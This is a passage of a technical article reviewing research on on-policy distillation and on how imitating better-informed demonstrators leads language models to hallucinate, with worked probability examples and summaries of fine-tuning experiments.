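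Earlier work had also credited on-policy training with preserving a model's other abilities. In this study, how well those abilities were preserved depended mainly on the learning rate. The average score on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 percentage points at the lower rate and fell by 11 to 14 points at the higher rate.

### Which cause mattered more

Under forward KL, whether the student trained on its own text or the teacher's made almost no difference to accuracy on the training tasks, so compounding errors did little harm there. But the teachers' answers averaged only 94 to 135 tokens, which leaves errors little room to accumulate. Piskorz and colleagues also ran a mathematics experiment in which answers averaged 622 tokens. Student-written text with reverse KL did best, and the four combinations of text source and KL direction, each tried at two learning rates, scored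 between 53.3% and 59.0%, compared with 53.1% before training. They treat this advantage as suggestive because they ran each condition once and reported its best checkpoint on the test problems.

The direction of KL mattered more, but reverse KL usually did worse than forward KL, the opposite of what we would expect if mode-covering were the more important cause of the shortfall. Two temperature settings made mode-covering less harmful under forward KL. The researchers lowered the teacher's temperature to 0.5, which left less variety for the student to cover. In the science and medical tests, they also sampled the student's answers at 0.5, which suppresses the improbable tokens that forward KL tends to leave in the student's distribution.

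*Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) also tested all four combinations, but reports the opposite result for Qwen3 models. Reverse KL consistently gave higher accuracy, whichever model wrote the prefixes. With an eight-billion-parameter teacher, student-written prefixes and training on 128 tokens, reverse KL raised accuracy on a set of 500 mathematics problems from 34.4% to 43.2%. Reinforcement learning afterwards could reverse the order. In a run with longer training text, the reverse-KL student's accuracy fell from about 45% to 36%, while the forward-KL student's rose from about 40% to 45%.

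A third comparison falls in between. Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, distilled an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into one with 1.7 billion. On the same 500 problems, ordinary distillation reached 63.8%, while training on the student's own text reached 67.2% with forward KL and 67.8% with reverse KL. So 3.4 of the 4 points gained came with the switch to the student's text. The ordinary version also used different software and an additional loss term, so this isn't a clean test of exposure bias. On three smaller contest sets, the differences were mostly about a point and did not all favour on-policy training.

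These studies do not show which of the two causes matters more in general. When answers are short and the student can follow its teacher closely, neither remedy has much to fix. Errors have more chance to compound in longer answers, and reverse KL can help a small student or destabilise its training, depending on the setup.

### Keeping valid alternatives

Reverse KL can leave the student with fewer high-entropy predictions than its teacher, a drawback that average accuracy can hide. Jin and colleagues measured the entropy of each next-token prediction while the teacher and the distilled student solved contest problems. An entropy of 1.0 corresponds to a choice among about 2.7 equally likely tokens. Predictions at or above this level made up 18.5% of the teacher's tokens but only 6.8% of the student's. At these positions, a solution could often continue in several valid ways.

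Their remedy keeps reverse KL everywhere and adds forward KL at the roughly 15% to 20% of tokens where the teacher's entropy exceeds 0.8. The student has to keep the teacher's alternatives where the teacher is uncertain, but can concentrate on the most likely token elsewhere. To limit computation, the forward term includes only the teacher's 16 most probable tokens.

| Student size | Gain in average accuracy | Gain in problems solved at least once in eight attempts |
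|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.2 points | 1.4 points |
| 1.7 billion | 1.0 points | 2.4 points |
| 4 billion | 1.8 points | 5.1 points |

The gain is larger over eight attempts than over one, as one would expect if the student now tries more varied approaches. Variety alone was not enough, because a student trained with a standard bonus for high entropy stayed about as varied but solved fewer problems and matched the teacher less well at uncertain points.

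*Learning What to Imitate* (2026) uses the student's uncertainty instead of the teacher's. It mixes the two models' probabilities and gives the teacher more weight where the student is less certain. The paper addresses "confident conflicts", in which the student assigns high probability to one token but is trained to produce another. These conflicts are common on the teacher's text and rare on the student's. Many involve spaces, line breaks and mathematical notation, so the student may have to overwrite what it has learned just to adopt the teacher's formatting.

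A student with 1.7 billion parameters scored 71.0% on the 500 mathematics problems after fine-tuning on text sampled from this mixture, compared with 69.4% using the teacher's text and 70.6% using its own text. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, it scored 55.5% with the mixture, 51.6% with the teacher's text and 50.6% with its own. A drawback of this design is that the target stays close to the student's mistake when the student is confident and wrong.

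Ignoring part of the teacher's behaviour is sometimes useful. Piskorz and colleagues told a teacher to reason in Spanish and trained English-speaking students on its predictions. Nearly all the students switched to Spanish, except those trained with reverse KL on their own text. The researchers suggest that the teacher still assigned high probability to continuing an English answer in English, so these students could match its predictions without switching.

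### Teachers on unfamiliar text

On-policy distillation assumes that the teacher's predictions remain useful after the student's mistakes. But a student's muddled reasoning may be unlike anything the teacher would write, in which case the teacher has its own version of exposure bias. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this reversed exposure bias in *Backtracking When It Strays*. They measured it with Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b as teachers and a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 student already trained on each teacher's answers.

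On student-written text, the student consistently gave its own tokens higher probabilities than the teacher did. The scores therefore mostly penalized the student's tokens without indicating a better continuation. The teacher's predictions on student-written text also differed more from its predictions on its own text as the answers grew longer.

Neither measurement proves that the teacher was wrong. The average score on a student's own tokens is minus the reverse KL, so it is negative whenever the two models differ, even if the teacher is perfect. A good teacher should also make different predictions after different texts. A stronger test would have the teacher finish the student's partial answers and count how often the final answer is correct.

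Piskorz and colleagues provide more direct evidence from students trained with forward KL on their own text. Early in training, these students produced largely incoherent answers, and the teacher's entropy on the later tokens was close to its maximum, where every token in the vocabulary is equally likely. The KL divergence was small there because the student was equally uncertain. A low divergence can therefore mean that neither model can predict the next token. Training recovered because the teacher could still guide the first tokens, and as those improved, its predictions became informative further into the answer.

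Wang and colleagues propose a method that returns to the point where the reasoning went wrong. The student writes one step at a time, and the program stops it when the teacher's probability for a step falls below a threshold. The threshold is lower where the teacher is uncertain, since several continuations may be acceptable there. The program then finds the step where the teacher's probability dropped most sharply, and the teacher continues from just before it. The training example keeps the student's mistaken steps and adds a transition and the teacher's correction, so the student can learn to recover from mistakes. Hu and colleagues similarly had an operator back a robot out of trouble before trying again. Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of about 3% on reasoning tasks.

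Another approach is to give the teacher more information. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures*, give the teacher other attempts by the student at the same problem. The teacher's scores separated right answers from wrong ones better with two successful attempts and one failed attempt than with the other contexts they tried.

*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* concludes that distillation on the student's own outputs works only if the teacher and student reason in compatible ways and the teacher has abilities that the student's earlier training did not already cover. A teacher that scores higher than the student on benchmarks can still fail to meet these conditions.

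### Teachers that step in

A model that shops online or searches a database acts over several turns, and each action changes what it sees next. Standard on-policy distillation makes a bad action less likely in later episodes, but the model still takes it in the current one, and the rest of that episode may then be useless for training.

In *UOPD*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how much correcting a single action improves a student's success rate. Their student succeeded at about 14% of household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. When a teacher replaced one action at a randomly chosen turn, success rose to 16%. When the teacher instead replaced an action to which it had assigned a low probability, success rose to 26%. The student's parameters never changed, so the whole gain came from the correction putting the student in a better position.

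Their training method uses the same signal to decide when the teacher takes over. At first the teacher takes over on about 30% of turns, those where it has the least confidence in the student's proposed action, and this share later falls to 5%. On these turns the student learns to imitate the teacher's action by minimising forward KL. On the other turns the student takes its own action and trains with reverse KL. Forward KL suits the takeovers because it can teach actions that the student would seldom try.

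In WebShop, a simulated online shop, this raised the average score of a student with 1.5 billion parameters from 66.3 to 76.8, compared with 85.4 for the teacher. The gains in ALFWorld were smaller. With a three-billion-parameter student, success on unfamiliar tasks rose from 85.3% to 88.8%. Further tests with this student showed that each part of the method contributed:

| Version | Success on unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks |
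|---|---|
| Full method | 88.8% |
| Teacher's actions used as targets but not carried out | 84.3% |
| Teacher steps in at random turns | 83.8% |
| Teacher's actions carried out but not used as targets | 80.8% |

More help from the teacher was not always better. When the teacher's share of turns started at 50% and fell only to 30%, the WebShop score dropped from 82.4 to 69.9. By DAgger's reasoning, this may be because a student with so much help trains in situations it would not reach alone.

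### Why human demonstrators cannot fill this role

On-policy distillation requires the demonstrator's probabilities for text the student wrote, and human demonstrators cannot supply them. People cannot tell whether they would have written "therefore" with probability 0.3 or 0.03, so the score log π_T − log π_S cannot be computed.

Forward KL on the student's text is less demanding, because one sampled token after each prefix is enough to estimate its gradient. In principle, people could read a model's partial answers and write the next word, but this would take a lot of work. The 150 steps in the Thinking Machines experiment used about 77,000 prompts. If each prompt led to one 1,000-token answer, a person labelling one token a second would need more than ten working years. The student would also have to wait for labels before every update. People seldom do this work, and existing human text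 contains almost no continuations of a particular model's mistakes.

Distilling from a teacher trained on human text would not close the gap between the student and the people who wrote that text, because the teacher would itself be an imitator trained with log loss and would have whatever shortfall that produced. Like human writers, some commercial models provide text without probabilities, so researchers replace the token scores with written marking criteria or preferences between answers.

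People can compare finished answers, as the labellers did for Stiennon and colleagues. This also trains the model on its own text, but it gives only one judgement for a whole answer, and the goal changes from writing what people would have written to writing what they prefer.

Correcting an agent is more practical. The shopping tasks took about seven turns each, so a person could watch an episode and replace one bad action, much as operators do with robots. Deciding when to intervene would be harder, because Zhang and colleagues use the teacher's probabilities for this, while a person would have to notice the mistake unaided.

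## Imitating a demonstrator who knows more than the model

Suppose a customer asks a support desk about a late refund. An employee checks the customer's account and replies, "Your refund went out on Tuesday." The chat log records the reply but not the account details. A model trained on thousands of such logs learns to answer this question with a specific day, even when it has no access to account details.

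This can happen without any earlier mistake and without any disagreement between demonstrators. The argument that imitation leads to it has three premises.

1. The demonstrator acts on facts that the model cannot see.
2. Log loss rewards the model only for giving a high probability to what the demonstrator then did.
3. When the deciding fact is hidden, the lowest loss comes from giving each action the total probability of the facts that would have led to it.

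The trained model therefore behaves like someone who guesses the hidden fact and then acts as if they had observed it.

A demonstrator can know more than the model through skill as well as through access to secret files. For example, a person good at mental arithmetic may write that 17 × 23 is 391 without showing any working. A model that cannot do the calculation in one step learns from this example to guess when it should use a calculator.

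The third premise rests on a basic identity of probability. If h is the hidden fact and x is the demonstrator's text, then

$$P(x)=\sum_h P(x\mid h)\,P(h)$$

The right-hand side describes drawing a value of h according to its probability, then writing what the demonstrator would write knowing that value. Sampling directly from P(x) produces the same distribution of text, so the network's output can look as if it began with a guess at h even if the network has no separate guessing step.

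In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) consider a learner that can represent every policy that uses only its own observations. They prove that the policy among these with the lowest log loss averages the demonstrator's policy over all the situations that look the same to the learner. They call the difference between this averaged policy and the demonstrator's policy the imitation gap.

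### One question with four possible answers

Suppose someone asks what year a village school opened. The demonstrator knows the year and states it without hedging. The model assigns probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% to four different years. These probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that answers the model considers 40% likely are right 40% of the time.

The expected log loss is lowest, at 1.28, when the model states each year with exactly these probabilities. The demonstrator never wrote "I don't know", so any probability the model gives to that answer raises the loss.

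The faithful imitator is right when the year it draws is the true one, which has probability

$$0.4^2+0.3^2+0.2^2+0.1^2=0.30$$

Let a right answer score +1, a wrong answer −1 and an admission of ignorance 0.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 100% | 0% | 0% | +1 |
| Faithful imitator | 30% | 70% | 0% | −0.4 |
| Imitator that always takes the likeliest answer | 40% | 60% | 0% | −0.2 |
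| Always admits ignorance | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |

No policy limited to the model's information can reach +1, so one point of the shortfall comes from the missing fact. The faithful imitator loses another 0.4 points by copying the demonstrator's confidence. This second loss depends on the scoring. If wrong answers carried no penalty, the best policy would be to always guess the most likely answer.

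The whole answer can count as a single action, so the horizon is 1 and errors cannot compound. Unlimited data on other questions doesn't close the gap unless those questions bear on when this school opened. More examples of people stating dates only make the model more certain that the demonstrator would state one here. The model needs the fact itself, in its training data or in the prompt.

### Fine-tuning on answers the model does not know

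John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied a similar argument to fine-tuning in a 2023 talk, "RL and Truthfulness". According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he described a pretrained network as holding something like a graph of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching it to turn those facts into answers.

When the fine-tuning data includes a question about the genre of *Star Wars* and the network already stores the answer, it learns to output information it has stored. If the data includes a question about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film and the answer, *Solo*, isn't stored in the network, training on the correct label still pushes it to produce a title it had no basis for producing. Schulman concluded that correct answers can train a model to make things up. Wrong answers can instead train it to withhold information.

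Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, distinguishes two outcomes of training a model on an answer it hasn't already learned. The model may memorise that one question and answer, which does no harm but helps little with other questions. Or it may generalise and learn to answer questions even when it lacks the relevant facts. The people who write the training data cannot avoid such examples because they don't know which facts the model has learned.

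Some readers of Goldberg's post objected that fine-tuning can update all of a network's weights and so add the missing fact, just as pretraining does. That may well be true for *Solo*. But on questions outside the fine-tuning data, the model may have picked up the habit without the facts, and only experiments can show how far the habit spreads.

The same problem occurs when one model copies another. Schulman predicted that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers would learn to follow instructions but also to hallucinate more often, because they hold fewer facts than the model they imitate.

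### Taking a guess as evidence

An imitator's guess becomes part of the text it continues from. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why this can make its performance worse. In the paper's simplest example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. The demonstrator knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on recordings of this, without being told where the prize is, opens each box half the time.

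In the recordings, however, the opened box always contained the prize. So after the model picks a box at random, it predicts with certainty that the box contains the prize, although the correct probability is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

The mistake comes from one factor in Bayes' rule. Let a be the action, o what happens next and θ the hidden fact. The two ways of updating are

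$$\text{demonstrator chose } a:\quad P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

$$\text{model chose } a:\quad P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

The notation do(a) marks an action chosen without knowledge of θ. An informed demonstrator's action is evidence about θ, and the factor P(a | θ) measures how strong that evidence is. The model should omit this factor for its own actions when it infers θ, because it chose them without knowing θ. Training on recordings of the demonstrator teaches it only the update that includes the factor.

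In the school example, suppose the model writes "1902", to which it had given a 20% probability. The demonstrator only writes the true year, so given that text, the probability that the school was built in 1902 rises to 100%. There is then no reason to hedge in the next sentence, and the model may describe a school built under Edward VII.

Ortega and colleagues also simulated a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The demonstrator pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose an imitator starts with no preference, pulls arm 3 and wins nothing. The probability it gives to arm 3 being the best should fall from 20% to 8%. With the first formula it rises to 33%, because the formula counts the imitator's own pull as a choice by the demonstrator, and this outweighs the failure. Each further failure on arm 3 then doubles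 the odds that arm 3 is the best relative to each other arm.

In two of the three runs shown with the first formula, the imitator settled mostly on a wrong arm within 20 pulls. In all three runs with the second formula, it was mostly pulling the best arm by the end. Three runs per formula are only an illustration, but the calculation explains the pattern.

Neither more data nor a larger network removes this bias, because both only bring the model closer to the first formula. The bias is small when the rest of the text reveals the hidden fact. For example, a model that answers from a document in its prompt has to guess less, so it treats fewer of its own guesses as evidence.

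### A measured case of building on a false statement

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested whether models defend wrong answers with claims they reject when asked about them separately. They wrote 500 yes-or-no questions on each of three subjects: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator from a given state had attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. ChatGPT and GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, before giving any reasoning.

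When GPT-4 was asked whether 9677 is prime, it answered that it is not, because 13 × 745 = 9677. When asked separately, it answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were each shown the false claims from their own explanations of this kind, one at a time in a new session. ChatGPT identified 67% of its claims as false, and GPT-4 identified 87%.

Telling the models to think step by step reduced wrong answers to at most 10% on the prime number questions and 30% on the flight questions, and eliminated them on the senator questions. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining errors included a claim that it could identify as false when asked about it separately.

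These results are consistent with self-delusion. People who begin with "No, it isn't prime" have usually found a factor, so a factorisation is the most likely continuation. Zhang and colleagues likewise suggest that the models try to stay consistent with what they have already written. But developers had also trained both models on human preferences, so imitation may not be the only cause. The models date from 2023, and the researchers chose questions that are hard to answer without working through them step by step. The error rates are therefore weak evidence about ordinary questions or newer models that reason before they answer.

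These false claims also differ from the invented year of the school because the model had enough information to reject them. A knowledge gap can cause the first false statement, and the model can then make others that contradict what it would otherwise get right.

### Where the overconfidence lies

The model in the school example has well-calibrated probabilities, so calling it overconfident may seem odd. It gives the true year the probability that its information supports. Maximum-likelihood training encourages this calibration because it rewards accurate predictions of what the demonstrator will write, and this demonstrator writes only the truth.

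The overconfidence is in the text, because a reader sees "It opened in 1902", which people write when they are nearly sure, but doesn't see the 20% probability. Someone with access to the model can recover part of the missing information by asking again, since two independent answers to the school question would differ 70% of the time. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts at one question, although the prompt asked for an answer only if the model knew it. The paper also argues that training would lead to such errors even if the training data contained none.

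Repeated sampling is less informative when most demonstrators share a misconception, because a perfect copy repeats it as often as they do. A faithful imitator gives each answer as often as its demonstrators would, so it is calibrated about the world only to the extent that they are right.

### Whether interaction helps

DAgger, which collects the demonstrator's responses to the learner's own mistakes, does not change what the model learns from a single question. The demonstrator still answers with the true year, so the model learns the same average.

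Interaction stops the model from treating its first guess as evidence, but it also teaches the model to correct itself without access to the answer. Suppose the demonstrator reads the model's "1902" and either lets it stand or corrects it. That choice also depends on the hidden fact, so the model learns to keep 1902 in 20% of cases and otherwise to replace it with another year, chosen in proportion to the model's probabilities. Its final answer is a second draw from the original four probabilities, and it is still right 30% of the time.

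In longer tasks the learner may be able to discover the hidden fact. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies tasks in which the fact stays fixed throughout an episode. It proves that learners trained on their own behaviour can match the demonstrator's average reward per step as episodes get longer, under two main conditions. The learner's observations must eventually identify the fact, and the demonstrator must be able to recover from the learner's early mistakes with only a limited loss of reward. If ten wrong guesses lose one point each, the average loss over 1,000 steps is 0.01 points per step. The theorem doesn't help with one-question episodes, because they end with the first guess.

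Behaviour cloning has no such guarantee. Its ability to match the demonstrator on a five-armed machine with noisy feedback depended sharply on the amount of noise. In a failing case, the learner kept repeating its randomly chosen first arm and was right a fifth of the time, even after 2,000 steps. In a version of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the demonstrator knew the target speed, while the learner received only a signal showing whether it was running above or below that speed. Adding the learner's last five steps to its input made behaviour cloning worse, even though those steps contained useful information. DAgger did not show a similar decline.

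These tasks reveal the hidden fact as a side effect of acting. In many other tasks, the learner has to seek it out, and a demonstrator who already knows it has no reason to show how. The person at the support desk never asks when the refund was issued, so the logs contain no examples of that question. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) makes this point about exploration in general, and its method therefore needs an additional assumption about how much to penalize exploration, which the demonstrations cannot supply.

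Weihs and colleagues give an example in which the imitator does much worse than the demonstrator. An agent faces four doors. Opening the first is worth 1 point and requires a fixed code, which the agent can learn by trial and error. Of the other three, one is worth 2 points and two are worth −2, and their positions change in every episode. The demonstrator knows which door is worth 2 points and always opens it. The imitator doesn't know, so it opens one of the three at random and averages −0.67 points. It would do best to enter the code, but the demonstrator never does this. Reinforcement learning after imitation may not fix the problem, because the agent first has to unlearn the habit of opening the other doors and then find the code by chance.

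Their own method therefore imitates the demonstrator only where the learner's observations are enough to predict the demonstrator's action, and learns from rewards elsewhere. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) and *RAIL* (2026) instead train the teacher to act only on information that the student also has. The teacher performs somewhat worse, but the student can copy its behaviour. Doing the same with human writers would mean removing everything they know that the model doesn't, and nobody could list all of that. Training would show no error for anything missing from the list, and the model would guess at it.

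### A test with two copies of one model

In most comparisons, the demonstrator differs from the learner in ability as well as knowledge. Self-distillation comes closer to isolating the effect of knowledge, because the teacher and student start as the same model. The teacher receives extra information, such as a worked solution, and the student learns to match the teacher's predictions without that information.

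*Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that the teacher's reasoning became shorter and more confident as the extra information it received revealed more. Suppressing expressions of uncertainty in this way improved results in chemistry but lowered them in mathematics, so copying unearned confidence is not always harmful. Phrases such as "wait" or "maybe" can be padding, but they can also mark where a model would check its work or try another approach.

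*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) studied students that train on their own text. Those with a better-informed teacher used fewer words that mark doubt or a change of direction, and the teacher's signal discouraged "but" most strongly. The teacher's extra information clearly affected the text of models that reason at length, but had almost no effect on instruction-style answers. This supports the claim that training on the student's own outputs, which helps against compounding errors, is not enough to close a knowledge gap. The problem may not show up in the training loss. *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) cites work in which better-informed teachers penalised exploratory words, and the distillation loss fell without any gain in accuracy.

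### Demonstrating "I don't know"

Schulman thought fine-tuning data should include examples of demonstrators admitting ignorance, admitting an error or questioning a premise. In his view, these examples teach a model how to express uncertainty but not when to do so.

The reason is again that the demonstrator and the model know different things. Suppose the writers say "I don't know" to 10% of questions, and whether they say it has nothing to do with what the model knows. The model learns to say it 10% of the time on every question. Its average score on the school question rises only from −0.4 to −0.36, and it also says "I don't know" to a tenth of the questions it could have answered.

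Examples of people admitting ignorance help more when the same questions are hard for people and models. If writers usually admit ignorance about obscure villages, the model can learn to do the same, and this will often be correct. But the model is then responding to the kind of question, not to whether it has the answer. Copying another model's refusals has the same weakness, as Goldberg points out, because the two models have probably learned different facts.

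The examples would teach the right behavior if the people writing them first found out which questions the model can answer and wrote "I don't know" only for the rest. For this to carry over to new questions, the network must internally distinguish facts it has learned from those it hasn't. Schulman thought that models can do this, at least for simple questions.

Scoring the model's own answers can also teach it to say "I don't know" when it lacks the knowledge to answer. Under the scores used above, a model does best by answering only when its most likely answer has more than a 50% chance of being right, so it would decline the school question. Reinforcement learning can reward this behaviour directly, but the score must depend on whether answers are correct, and human raters may reward answers that only sound convincing. Goldberg adds that reinforcement learning can't reward "I don't know"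 if the model never says it, so the model may still need some demonstrations first.

### When the model knows more

A model can also know more than the person it imitates. Suppose a writer answers 80% of a set of medical questions correctly, and the model has enough information to answer 95% correctly. Log loss still rewards the model for reproducing the writer's answers, including the wrong ones. If the model can use its extra knowledge to predict which questions the writer gets wrong, it can copy those mistakes more accurately.

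Such a model may also ask for information it doesn't need. If a support worker asks customers which version of a program they use, a faithful copy asks too, even when it can tell the version from the error message. And if the worker says "I don't know", the model learns to say that in response to questions it could have answered.

The copy does as well as its demonstrator but worse than it could, so this is not a shortfall as defined at the start. An evaluator may underestimate what the copy can do. Users can see needless questions and refusals, which usually makes them less dangerous than invented facts.

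Someone writing about their own street knows things about it that no model was trained on, but knows far less than a large model about most other subjects. A model trained on that person's text may both invent details about the street and hold back what it knows about those other subjects.

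## Experiments on fine-tuning and hallucination

Schulman's argument implies that fine-tuning a model on correct answers it doesn't know will make it give more wrong answers to other questions. To test this, researchers have to find out what the model knew before fine-tuning.

### Sorting questions by what the model knows

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, ran a controlled test with PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model that had only been pretrained. Their questions asked for single facts, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They asked the model each question 170 times, varying the worked examples in the prompt and using both greedy decoding and sampling, then sorted the questions by the results.

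| Category | Answers before fine-tuning | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Greedy answer always right | 24% |
| Maybe known | Greedy answer sometimes right | 23% |
| Weakly known | Greedy answer never right, sampled answers sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | 36% |

They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown questions, each paired with its correct answer. They stopped training one version of each model when its accuracy on validation questions peaked, after 5 to 10 epochs, and trained another for 50 epochs, by which time it reproduced every answer in its training set. The test questions were about other facts, so a model could answer them only from what it had learned in pretraining.

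The models learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When accuracy peaked, they had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones, and models trained without the unknown examples reached almost the same accuracy. After 50 epochs, models trained on the mixed sets were less accurate than models trained on only the known examples from those sets, and the gap grew with the share of unknown examples. The unknown examples therefore reduced accuracy once the models had learned them, and not only by taking the place of useful ones.

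Gekhman and colleagues summarised the effect with a straight-line fit to the results after every epoch:

$$\text{accuracy (\%)}=36.9+7.3\,k-8.3\,u$$

Here k is the number of known examples the model has learned, divided by the size of the training set, and u is the corresponding fraction for unknown examples. The linear fit explains 86% of the variation in accuracy. If half the training set is unknown, learning all of that half lowers the predicted accuracy by about 4.2 points. The measured accuracy of the model trained on such a set fell by the same amount, from 43.0% at its peak to 38.8% after 50 epochs.

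The harm also spread to kinds of fact that were absent from the training set. For example, a model that learned where unfamiliar places are could get worse at naming the founders of organisations. The coefficient for unknown examples was −3.0 on the kinds of fact absent from training and −8.3 on the kinds included in it. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model had probably learned a general habit of giving answers that its knowledge did not support.

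Their accuracy figures don't measure that habit directly. These models answered every question, because every training example contained an answer. They were nearly always wrong on unknown questions however long they trained, so the drop in accuracy came from questions they could have answered correctly. A model trained only on unknown examples got 95.6% of highly known test questions right at its peak and 55.8% after 50 epochs. Schulman's argument is mainly about questions a model doesn't know the answer to, so it needs a different test.

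### What a model answers when it doesn't know

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied those questions with the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. They started from what log loss rewards when a network cannot learn the individual answers. The network can still lower its loss by giving the same distribution of answers, P, to every unfamiliar question:

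$$P_{\text{unf}}=\arg\min_{P}\sum_{i\in U}-\log P(y_i)$$

U is the set of unfamiliar training examples, and y_i is the answer to example i. The best P assigns each answer a probability equal to its share of the answers in U. Kang and colleagues called this distribution an intelligent "blind guess" and predicted that a fine-tuned model would fall back on it whenever a new question was unfamiliar. The same averaging causes the imitation gap, but here the fact is missing from the network instead of the prompt.

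The first test of the prediction used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. One model was fine-tuned on questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. A second model's training data had the same even spread for familiar questions, but half the answers to unfamiliar questions were B and half were C. On familiar test questions, both models gave the correct letter the highest probability. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached an even spread over the four letters, and the second model's approached an even split between B and C.

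The next experiment used three sets of labels for short-answer trivia questions. The first set gave the true answer to every question. The second replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know". The third contained the same number of "I don't know" labels but placed them at random.

As test questions became less familiar, the first model gave more wrong answers and the second said "I don't know" more often. The third model's mix of responses did not depend on how familiar the question was. This confirms the earlier argument that training examples that admit ignorance teach the right behaviour only if they match what the model itself doesn't know. The second model also applied its labels correctly to new questions, so it must have had some internal signal of whether a question was familiar, as Schulman had supposed.

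These experiments support the knowledge-gap account more directly than a drop in accuracy does, because they changed only the labels on unfamiliar examples and the model's guesses changed with them. This evidence is limited to one model and short answers. Kang and colleagues leave open what happens when a model is partly familiar with a subject, as it often is in practice.

### Labels from a larger model

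Schulman also predicted that small models would hallucinate more if they learned from the answers of larger ones. *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis* (Wee and Baghdadi, 2024) tested this with two versions of LLaMA, which had 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model answered a set of trivia questions. Its correct answers became training labels, and its wrong answers were replaced with "I don't know". The researchers then fine-tuned the smaller model on either its own labels or the larger model's, and tested it on 17,524 new questions. After five epochs, the results were as follows.

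| Source of the labels | Wrong | Right | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The smaller model | 426 | 6,614 | 10,484 |
| The larger model | 1,134 | 7,475 | 8,915 |

Wee and Baghdadi compared the two versions at five training lengths. On average, labels from the larger model raised the number of wrong answers by 125% and the number of right answers by 11%. They take this to confirm the prediction.

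The percentages make the result look worse than it is, because wrong answers started from a much lower base. Across all five training lengths, the larger model's labels led to 3,935 more right answers and 3,937 more wrong ones. If a right answer scores one point and a wrong answer minus one, the additional answers barely change the total. They would do harm only where one wrong answer outweighs one right answer.

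The experiment also has a confound. The larger model got more questions right, so fewer of its labels were "I don't know", and that difference by itself would probably make a model decline less often. Kang and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the number of "I don't know" labels fixed and changing only which questions received them.

### Forgetting caused by similar facts

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues offer a different explanation for the lost accuracy in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). They fine-tuned a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested it on other highly known facts. Accuracy on the test facts reached 93% within the first two epochs, as the model learned the question format. It then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. When the researchers left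 the unknown facts out of the training set, accuracy ended at 96%. Larger Qwen and Llama models showed the same pattern.

They considered three possible causes. The model may learn a habit of answering without knowledge, as Schulman argued. It may run out of room to store facts. Or new facts may interfere with stored facts about similar things.

To test whether a shortage of storage causes forgetting, Kaplan and colleagues taught models that invented places were in particular countries. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The models learned both kinds completely. With a million new facts, name-like places lowered accuracy on held-out real places by 39 percentage points. Random identifiers lowered it by only 0 to 4 points, however many the models learned. A simple shortage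 of storage should have caused similar losses with both kinds.

They also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens of a place-like name with random ones. Before fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between the network's internal representations of each kind and those of real cities, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. The kinds with higher similarity also had a larger loss of accuracy after fine-tuning on 10,000 new facts.

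| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Loss on held-out facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

A simplified model of memory shows why similarity would matter. Suppose the network represents each place by a vector k and each country by a vector u, and retrieves a fact by choosing the country with the highest score for that place. One small training step on a new place j in country a changes the score of country y for a stored place h by

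$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\;u_a-\bar u\rangle\,\langle k_j,\;k_h\rangle$$

where η is the learning rate, ū is the average of the country vectors weighted by the model's current prediction, and angle brackets denote the inner product. The last factor is the overlap between the two places. When the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, Greece's score for Milan also rises, because the two vectors overlap. Enough steps of this kind can push Greece above Italy. A random identifier barely overlaps with Milan, so learning its country has little effect.

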